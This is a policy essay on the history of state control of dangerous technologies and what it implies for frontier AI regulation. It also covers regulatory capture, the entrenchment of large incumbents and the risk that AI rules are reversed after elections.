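The United States regulated users too, at first only in wartime. German agents had blown up a munitions depot in New Jersey in 1916. In October 1917, six months after entering the war, U.S. Congress (1917) required a licence to make, sell, buy or possess explosives, with a few exceptions, such as miners working under a licensed foreman. The Bureau of Mines could refuse anyone it had reason to believe was "disloyal or hostile", so people could lose their livelihood on suspicion, though they could appeal. The *Federal Explosives Act* (U.S. Congress, 1941) revised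 the system 19 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress repealed it in 1970 and replaced it with permanent rules (U.S. Code, 1995).

### Radio

Before the First World War, companies and thousands of amateurs ran most American radio stations. The largest company, American Marconi, was a subsidiary of a British firm. After the *Titanic* sank, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required licences and let the president close or take over stations in wartime, with compensation. President Wilson used this power on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war. The Navy took over 53 commercial stations, according to Linwood Howeth's official *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). Amateurs had to shut their stations down.

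Navy control helped the technology in one way, by letting manufacturers combine each other's inventions. They held patents that blocked one another from building the best equipment, until the Navy agreed to protect its suppliers from patent claims.

Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, wanted the Navy to keep control of radio after the war. He told a House committee in December 1918 that radio had to be a monopoly because stations interfered with each other. Amateurs and companies objected, and some members of Congress resented that the Navy had bought Marconi's coastal stations without their approval. The committee shelved the bill in January 1919. In 1920, the Navy returned the stations it had not bought.

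Naval officers still wanted to keep long-distance radio out of British hands. As Hugh Aitken describes in *The Continuous Wave* (1985), they urged General Electric not to sell its most powerful transmitters to British Marconi. General Electric instead bought American Marconi and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. RCA limited foreign ownership to 20 per cent and let an admiral attend its board meetings. Congress had refused to create a public monopoly, but RCA and its partners pooled their patents and formed something close to a private monopoly. The Justice Department sued them under antitrust law in 1930.

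### Atomic energy

The United States government built the atomic bomb, so it had no private owner to displace. Companies such as DuPont ran plants under contract, but the Army controlled the wartime Manhattan Project. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress transferred control from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it a monopoly over the core of the technology, as the Michigan Law Review article *Nuclear Power* explains.

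The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all "fissionable material" in the United States, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The commission also owned every plant that produced this material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could operate the commission's plants as contractors, under frequent inspection. Congress cancelled patents on making bombs and promised compensation to anyone who lost property. People who passed on atomic secrets to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

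The monopoly protected nuclear material better than it protected secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had already given bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. The Act also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner, which built its own bomb by 1952.

Civilian nuclear power developed slowly under these rules. Information about producing power from fissionable material was secret by default, so a utility could not plan a reactor without government clearance. By 1954 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, and extreme secrecy seemed less useful, according to *Atomic Energy Acts*. Republicans in Congress had also long favoured private ownership. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Many companies still hesitated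 until the Price-Anderson Act limited their liability.

Britain opened a large state-owned nuclear power station in 1956, more than a year before the first comparable American plant, so state ownership alone does not explain America's slow start.

### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a private culture collection and received three vials. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because possessing the bacteria was legal, as Jessica Stern recounts in *Toxic Terror* (2000). Nobody had fallen ill, but within a year Congress ordered rules on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that sent or received them had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Laboratories that already had such pathogens and did not ship them were exempt.

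Congress closed this gap after someone posted letters containing anthrax in autumn 2001, killing five people. A June 2002 law, still in force, requires almost every laboratory that possesses a listed pathogen to register, and requires the FBI to check each person with access. But the FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a government employee with legitimate access.

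The rules made research much less efficient. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied American work on anthrax and Ebola and found that the cost per published paper rose two- to fivefold after the new laws. Controlling physical samples was also becoming less effective, because scientists were learning to make some viruses without them. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from a published genetic sequence and DNA ordered by post.

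### Airport screening

Before September 2001, airlines paid private contractors to screen passengers under federal rules. The contractors paid low wages, and staff turnover averaged 126 per cent a year at 19 large airports, according to a 2000 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, a new law transferred the work to a federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, and gave it one year to staff the checkpoints.

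The agency met the deadline by hiring more than 50,000 screeners. The rush was expensive, and the cost of one recruitment contract grew from $104 million to $741 million. The screening was not obviously effective either. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past the agency's screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

Congress changed who screened airline passengers, but part of the problem was the government's own rules. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) notes that passengers could carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, and the hijackers used small knives. Even a private screener who followed the rules perfectly might have let the knives through.

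### Encryption and recombinant DNA

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market products only with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million a second could try them all in 13 days. Foreign customers had little reason to buy such weak protection when programmers in other countries could write something stronger.

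Officials also could not stop people from copying encryption software. Phil Zimmermann released his free encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

The Clinton administration tried to build government access into encryption hardware. Its Clipper chip, announced in 1993, encrypted phone calls with a key that officials could use to listen if they had legal authority. Two federal agencies each held half of the key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat this access and keep the encryption. The chip used a checksum to verify the data that let the government find the key. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer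 could generate fake data until some passed. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government relaxed most export controls on encryption in January 2000.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, which helped intelligence agencies. They also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the old export-strength keys.

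Scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, limited their own research before any government acted. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments, and the pause largely held. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

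This is the best historical case for letting developers govern themselves, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Most of the researchers worked in universities and depended on public grants, so the institutes could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists could speak freely at Asilomar because few of them had commercial interests, and that this was no longer true. The rules soon came under competitive pressure. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet approved. Frontier developers face much stronger commercial pressure and do not depend on government grants.

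| Technology | Who held it | Trigger | Instrument | What followed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, Britain, 1875 | Private companies | Canal explosion | Factory licences and inspection | Durable control of factories | Overstretched inspectors |
| Explosives, US, 1917 | Companies and users | War and sabotage | Wartime licences | Permanent rules in 1970 | Refusals on suspicion |
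| Radio, US, 1917 | Companies and amateurs | War | Temporary Navy control | Return to owners, then RCA | Silenced amateurs and a private near-monopoly |
| Atomic energy, US, 1946 | The Army | Atomic bombings | State ownership and secrecy | Private reactors from 1954 | Slower civilian research and a break with Britain |
| Pathogens, US, 1996 and 2002 | Laboratories | Plague order, then anthrax letters | Registration and personal checks | Control still in force | Much costlier research |
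| Airport screening, US, 2001 | Airlines and contractors | September 11 attacks | Federal workforce | Federal control, poor test results | Expensive rapid hiring |
| Encryption, US, 1990s | Companies and programmers | Fear of losing access to messages | Export controls and Clipper | Controls largely abandoned in 2000 | Weak security that lingered |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mostly university scientists | Scientists' own concern | Voluntary pause, then grant conditions | Research resumed under guidelines | Delayed experiments |

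### What successful control had in common

Control worked best when it rested on something physical that officials could find. British inspectors could count the barrels in a building, and every airline passenger has to pass through a checkpoint. Training a frontier model creates a similar bottleneck because it takes huge numbers of advanced chips in large data centres, so a model can be controlled during training much like explosives in a factory. But the finished model is a set of files, and once the developer has published its weights, controlling it is more like trying to recall PGP.

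Export law could stop Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though it had failed to stop encryption, because customers had no copy of the model and used it through a service that Anthropic could switch off.

Government control is also easier when only a few organisations hold the technology. A handful of inspectors could visit Britain's explosives factories, but not every quarry that used explosives. There are few frontier AI developers today, which makes control easier. But more developers are just behind them, and some publish their models' weights, so officials who supervise only the leaders may find the same capability elsewhere a year or two later.

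The state also needs to be able to see violations. An illegal radio station reveals its position whenever it transmits, while a vial of plague can sit unnoticed in a freezer. AI falls in between, since releases are public but in-house use is not. The 1875 Act dealt with hidden dangers through surprise inspections and compulsory accident reports, and both would suit data centres.

Most of these governments acted after a shock and usually took two months to a year to pass a law, so the lack of a federal statute five months after the Hugging Face breach is not yet evidence that Congress will do nothing. A small shock could be enough. Three people died on the Regent's Canal, and nobody was hurt in the Harris case. But the rules that followed the Harris case were narrow, and Congress extended them to possession only after people had died.

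### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The US government's 1946 monopoly on atomic energy is weak evidence that a government can take a technology away from companies, though supporters of state control often cite it because it was the most complete. The Atomic Energy Act kept private owners out of an industry that the state had created, at a time when plutonium had hardly any customers. A government that nationalised a frontier AI developer would have to deal with its investors, employees and millions of customers.

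The government also helped create AI. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that states funded the technology and shaped its market, so calling them latecomers is wrong. That may strengthen the public's claim to a say in AI. But paying for research is different from owning the plants and employing or vetting everyone who works there, as the government did with the bomb.

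The physical comparison also has limits. The 1946 Act exempted facilities that could not make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time, much as AI bills exempt developers below a computing threshold. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and physics keeps that amount from falling very far. By contrast, the computing that language models need for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, as Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). If that continued for four years, the amount would halve six times:

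2⁶ = 64

A model that takes $1 billion of computing to train today could then cost about $16 million to match, even if chip prices did not fall. Officials could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but they would have to supervise more and more developers, and eventually computing would no longer be a bottleneck. Controlling computing can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably cannot prevent it permanently.

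The Business Times concedes that the nuclear analogy has some force for the most capable models but not for data centres and chips, which it treats as a matter of supply and resources. For enforcement, however, data centres and chip factories are the parts of AI that most resemble an enrichment plant, because inspectors can find them and guards can protect them.

The nuclear record also suggests that governments control materials better than ideas. In 1979 the US government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Someone who knows the design still needs plutonium, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights has the equivalent of the finished device and needs only computers to run it.

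### How far the precedents can be trusted

People remember the technologies that states managed to control, but a list of successes cannot show how often such attempts fail. England required licences for printing until 1695, when Parliament let the law lapse. Printing and encryption involved information that people could copy easily, so they may be better precedents for published model weights than technologies that were made in guarded factories. A complete record would also include technologies that looked dangerous but caused no disaster when states left them alone, and nobody has a full list of those.

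Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute sees the history of state control, especially over communications, as a warning against trying it with AI. The history of radio partly supports him, since the Navy silenced amateurs and then helped create a dominant company. But wartime control also freed manufacturers from a patent deadlock, and the British explosives industry operated under licences for a century. His objection is much stronger against monopolies than against safety rules for private companies.

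The most worrying difference from AI is that most of these governments could learn from the disaster that prompted them to act. Parliament could rewrite the law after the barge exploded because the explosion destroyed only a small part of London. If the first serious failure of a frontier model were irreversible, governments would not get a second attempt. Smaller incidents might give warning, as the Harris case did, but nobody can count on them coming first.

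The precedents therefore give good support to licensing and inspecting the few sites where developers train frontier models, but much weaker support to recalling models that have spread or nationalising the companies. They also show that a government can establish its powers before it needs them. President Wilson could take over radio stations on the first day of the war because Congress had passed a law allowing it five years earlier. That law limited the power to emergencies, so when the Navy wanted to keep control in peacetime, it needed Congress's approval.

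## Regulatory capture and the advantage to large incumbents

After the Navy gave up control of American radio, an admiral attended board meetings at RCA, the company that came to dominate the industry. Critics of government leadership expect officials and frontier AI developers to grow similarly close. They fear regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's, and entrenchment, in which rules protect established firms from competitors. If they are right, a public authority with the final say over AI might use that power on behalf of the companies it is meant to control.

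### Why industries get the rules they want

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was a limit on oil imports, which cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Spread over about 200 million people, that was $25 each, too little to make most of them study the policy or campaign against it. The limit was worth as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash. Split among 100 companies, that would have been $25 million a year each, enough to justify hiring lobbyists and contributing to election campaigns. A politician who opposed the limit would have made a few powerful enemies and won hardly any votes.

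An industry could ask for government subsidies, but new companies would then enter the market to share them. Stigler therefore expected politically powerful industries to seek control over entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start up since Congress created it in 1938.

An industry may capture the rules that govern its competitors. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Frontier AI threatens many established professions, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might all try to sway a central AI regulator.

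Stigler's theory is mostly about votes and money. Later writers added that regulators depend on companies for information. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in AI are often the dominant companies. ProMarket (2021), in an account of Stigler's theory, notes that an industry can also reward its friends with jobs after they leave politics. An official who hopes to work for OpenAI one day might hesitate to block its next model, even if nobody there has offered anything.

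Capture does not always favour the largest firms. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market.

### How to tell capture from ordinary influence

A company that lobbies for a rule may be right about the rule, and a good rule may happen to benefit the company. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think critics diagnose capture far too easily. They would require evidence of three things:

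- a definition of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift

A famous letter from 1892 shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views and would shield them from harsher laws. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by an interested observer. It does not establish what the commission later did.

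The test is useful for accusations about AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had tried to influence policy, and had endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law. It also had a possible motive, because it already published a safety framework and the law would make competitors do the same. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cover Anthropic but not most start-ups. To establish capture, Sacks would have had to show that the law served the public worse than the alternatives and that Anthropic had caused this deliberately.

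Companies rarely write down that they want to harm the public, so the test will miss some real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

They also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the rules. Stigler's followers often treated any capture as a reason to deregulate, which makes sense only when the capture is strong.

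Deregulation can also result from capture. In what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture," an industry gets rules weakened or no longer enforced, against the public interest. One method is to have a national government override stricter local rules, as when federal banking regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. OpenAI has asked Congress to override state AI laws, which would have a similar effect if the federal replacement were weaker. Even then, the request would not necessarily be an example of capture, because a single national standard could also save companies the cost of complying with many different laws.

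### How fixed costs protect large companies

A regulator can entrench incumbents even if no company has captured it, because many compliance costs are the same for firms of every size. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, drug testing and American banking reform. Both aimed at health or safety, but large firms could bear the costs much more easily than small ones.

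Suppose every AI developer must spend $10 million a year on audits, lawyers and reports.

| Developer's annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% |

The same rule is 1,000 times more burdensome for the smallest developer than for the largest. The largest would hardly notice the cost, while the smallest might have to close or sell itself to a competitor.

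The best evidence that this happens in digital markets comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted companies' use of personal data since May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect. The economists compared groups of apps launched before and after that date, allowing for their age, and found that the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2 per cent.

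Users probably lost little from the apps that left, which accounted for only 3.3 per cent of usage on average. The fall in entry mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40 per cent, which suggests that many of the missing apps would have been popular. Janßen and colleagues use a model of consumer demand to estimate that the benefit to users would eventually fall by about a third. This estimate leaves out any benefits of better privacy that users did not notice.

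It is hard to be sure that the GDPR caused all of this, because the law affected apps worldwide and left no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 per cent of those from six countries outside the EU. The timing points to the GDPR, as does the fact that apps asking for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter. Entry to Apple's store also fell by about half, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the decline.

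Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied whether the GDPR benefited large companies. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France and recorded which outside companies supplied each site with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers. Sites tended to keep the large ones, which raised market concentration by 17 per cent. The increase came mainly from Google and Facebook gaining share.

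Overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, it was still 6.3 per cent higher. The effect may have faded because officials barely enforced the law and fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. But the use of suppliers had been growing for years, so it might have recovered anyway. The study therefore provides good evidence that large companies gained briefly, but weaker evidence that the gain lasted.

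### Does the GDPR evidence apply to frontier AI?

The app market was full of small developers who could launch a product for very little money, so even modest compliance costs could drive them out. Frontier AI developers have already spent far more to enter their market. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $10 million compliance bill adds 1 per cent. Computing costs keep far more companies out of frontier AI than audits would.

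Approval delays could entrench incumbents more than paperwork does. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a day on staff and computing. A three-month wait for approval would cost it about $90 million, nine times the annual compliance bill, before it had earned anything from its model. A large company could pay for the wait with income from its other products. A regulator worried about entrenchment should therefore give reviewing models quickly a higher priority than reducing paperwork.

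Businesses that buy AI could also behave as the websites did. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer large suppliers because they expect these suppliers to comply better with the law, which reduces the customer's own legal risk. A hospital that could be liable for an unsafe model might choose OpenAI over an unknown start-up, even if the start-up's model were just as safe.

The GDPR is a closer precedent for rules that apply to the many small companies building applications on other people's models. A law that required each of them to run the same safety tests as a frontier developer could drive thousands of them out of the market while doing little about the most dangerous systems.

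### How AI companies try to influence policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Seven thought companies gained influence from their high status. The interviews help identify how capture might happen, but 17 people's opinions cannot show how often it does.

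The concern about weak regulation fits the industry's record. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Corrosive capture therefore seems the more immediate danger in AI, though that could change if a licensing system gave incumbents an advantage to protect.

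Companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI reported to Congress that it spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, and Meta reported about $26 million, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules over separate state laws. It named Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's frontier AI law, as the first candidate it would oppose. Meta set up its own political committees that year. On the other side, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports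 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Such spending can make commercial sense. In the earlier example of European fines, a three-month delay for testing would cost the developer about $1.25 billion in profits. A $100 million campaign against the testing rule would pay for itself if it reduced the rule's chance of passing by more than 8 percentage points. Several companies could also split the cost of the campaign.

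The spending shows that companies are trying to change policy, which is part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but it does not show that they succeeded or that the result harmed the public. The industry is also divided, which makes a regulator harder to capture than if every company wanted the same thing. But Anthropic's money does not make the contest fair to the public, since frontier developers are funding both sides.

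People also move between companies and government. Michael Kratsios was the US government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, became an executive at the AI company Scale AI, and returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic that year. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Britain's watchdog for former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company for two years after leaving office.

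None of these moves proves capture. Governments need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked for a developer. But officials who move in the same professional circles as developers may come to share their assumptions, which Carpenter and Moss discuss as "cultural capture". A waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, though it might also deter good candidates from government work.

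### Four replies to the objection

The simplest protection against entrenchment is to exempt small firms. Illinois's SB 315 sets a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's law. In the compliance example, the developer with $50 million in revenue would then pay nothing, and a developer just above the threshold would pay 2 per cent. Few companies would turn down growth to avoid that cost.

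Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion, though it had no product to sell. A developer like that could train a dangerous model while staying below any revenue threshold. It would be safer to apply basic safety duties according to computing power or capability, and to use revenue only to decide who must pay for expensive extras. The FRONTIER Act roughly does this, covering developers by computing power and requiring only the richest to retain an outside assessor.

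Public comment is supposed to reduce a regulator's dependence on industry for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information related to AI. Allowing for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

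This is encouraging, but citations measure what people send to officials, not whether it changes their minds. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Public comments also cannot replace information that only developers have, such as the results of unpublished tests. An agency would need the power to demand those results, and staff who could interpret them.

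Several regulators are harder to capture than one. If a federal agency were lenient with OpenAI, California or the European Commission could still investigate. But this protection disappears if companies can choose who regulates them. Carpenter and Moss describe banks arranging their business to fall under the least strict regulator. The same problem could affect private assessors if developers choose and pay them. This concern is relevant to California's SB 813, a bill to license such assessors, which OpenAI and Anthropic back.

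Having many regulators can also worsen entrenchment. If five regulators each imposed compliance costs of $10 million, the total would equal the $50 million company's entire revenue but only 0.1 per cent of the $50 billion company's. Regulators could avoid most of this by accepting the same audit and test results while keeping their own powers to investigate and punish.

The most persuasive reply is that companies write the rules themselves when governments do not. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its pledge to pause development because the pledge was voluntary. An industry that sets its own rules does not need to capture a regulator, so even a partly captured regulator is better than none if it still forces developers to report incidents.

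But a captured regulator can leave the public worse off if it blocks better rules. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent with no rules, 0.6 per cent under a weak federal law and 0.4 per cent under strict state laws. The federal law is an improvement if it adds to the state laws or if there are none, but it raises the risk by half if it replaces them. Congress could reduce this danger by making federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. A weak federal law may also reassure voters who would otherwise demand more, as Olney expected the railway commission to do.

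### Fewer developers, more power

Entrenchment might seem to help safety. In Gan's model of the AI race, two developers race less hard than three, and officials could also inspect two more easily. Someone who cared only about slowing the race might welcome a rule that drove companies out.

The remaining companies would have more power over customers and the government. If only two developers could supply the models that hospitals and the military relied on, officials would find it very hard to suspend either of them. Stigler also expected more concentrated industries to put more resources into campaigns for favourable laws. A regulator whose rules eliminated competitors would therefore face richer and better organised lobbyists the next time it tried to stop a release. A common rule on speed can slow every developer without removing any, so a government can make the industry safer without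 making it more concentrated.

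## Policy reversal and political volatility

Even a regulator that no company controls can lose its powers after an election. Critics of government leadership doubt that a state can steer AI for long when each new president may undo the last one's work. Developers will base their plans on a rule only if the government has made a credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because breaking it would be hard for the government or damaging to it.

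### Why governments break sincere promises

A government can have good reason to break a promise even if it has made no mistakes and its goals have not changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If the government said it would never pay for dams there, and people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan in advance is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

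A regulator of frontier AI could face the same problem. Suppose it promises to block any model without a certain safeguard, which developers can add only during training. A given model would bring society $10 billion in benefits. The safeguard would cost $2 billion and cut the model's expected harm from $6 billion to $1 billion.

| What happens | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|
| The developer adds the safeguard | $7 billion |
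| The developer skips it and the regulator allows the release | $4 billion |
| The developer skips it and the regulator blocks the release | Nothing |

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to add a $2 billion safeguard to an AI system and promises to block the release otherwise. If the developer skips the safeguard, allowing the release does more good than keeping the promise. A developer that expects the regulator to give in will therefore skip the safeguard and save the money. If the law allowed no exceptions, the developer would add the safeguard.

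Elections create a further difficulty, which the political scientist Terry Moe analysed in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Politicians who set up an agency know that their opponents may one day run it. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) explains that they try to protect their policy with detailed statutes and fixed terms for officials. Their opponents usually have enough votes to demand changes of their own. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter, these opponents ask for appeals and other procedures that slow the agency down. The resulting agency can last but work badly. For example, if Congress wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into law, it would stop a hostile president from raising the threshold but also prevent a worried one from lowering it as training became more efficient.

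Even a modest risk of repeal adds up over time. If a rule has a 15 per cent chance of repeal each year, its chance of lasting ten years is:

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

The risk of repeal probably rises when power changes hands. Suppose the chance of repeal is 4 per cent in ordinary years and 50 per cent in each of two years when a new president takes office. A rule then has an 18 per cent chance of lasting the decade, but an 88 per cent chance of lasting three ordinary years. Governments can therefore promise a short measure, such as the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants, much more credibly than a permanent one.

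### The record since 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report their largest training runs. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it, so the requirement had no other legal basis when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The department had also set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 3 June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to oppose unnecessary foreign regulation of American products. The centre kept testing models by agreement with developers, so the change was smaller than one might expect from the new name.

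Policy on chip exports has changed more often. In its last days, the Biden administration published a framework that sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025, but two days before then the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the framework. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and in July it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences.

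In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Alibaba could buy 75,000 of them and Tencent twice as many, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had reached the buyers by that date, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress now want to ban sales of the most advanced chips to China permanently.

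The European Union amended its AI Act to delay duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to The National Law Review, and moved the start to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier developers.

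| Measure | Legal form | Start | Reversal | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 months |
| US AI Safety Institute | Departmental decision | November 2023 | The department changed its name and remit in June 2025 | 19 months |
| Chip-export framework | Agency rule | January 2025 | The department abandoned it in May 2025 | 4 months |
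| H20 licence requirement | Agency letter | April 2025 | The department promised licences in July 2025 | 3 months |
| Limits on selling H200-class chips to China | Agency rule | October 2022 | Trump allowed approved sales in December 2025 | 38 months |
| EU high-risk duties | Statute | August 2024 | An amending law delayed them in July 2026 | 24 months |

Legal form is a poor guide to how long these measures lasted. One agency rule lasted four months and another more than three years, longer than the EU statute went without amendment. Timing seems to have mattered more, since the Biden administration published the chip framework five days before it left office. The table leaves out measures that survived, such as California's frontier AI law, so it cannot show how often each legal form fails.

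The legal form of a policy affects how it can be reversed. Trump ended Biden's executive order on AI with a signature. The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties in November 2025, but it took eight months to get the delay through the Parliament and the member states, and the duties remained law. American export rules are unusually easy to change because Congress exempted them from most of the procedures, and much of the court review, that apply to other agency rules.

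### What volatility does

Developers that expect a rule to disappear have a reason to wait. Suppose a company can prepare for a new rule now for $100 million or rush the work just before the deadline for $130 million. If the rule has a 15 per cent chance of disappearing before the company starts the rushed work, waiting costs $110.5 million on average, so preparing now is cheaper. If the chance is 50 per cent, waiting costs $65 million on average. Waiting is cheaper on average whenever the chance is above about 23 per cent.

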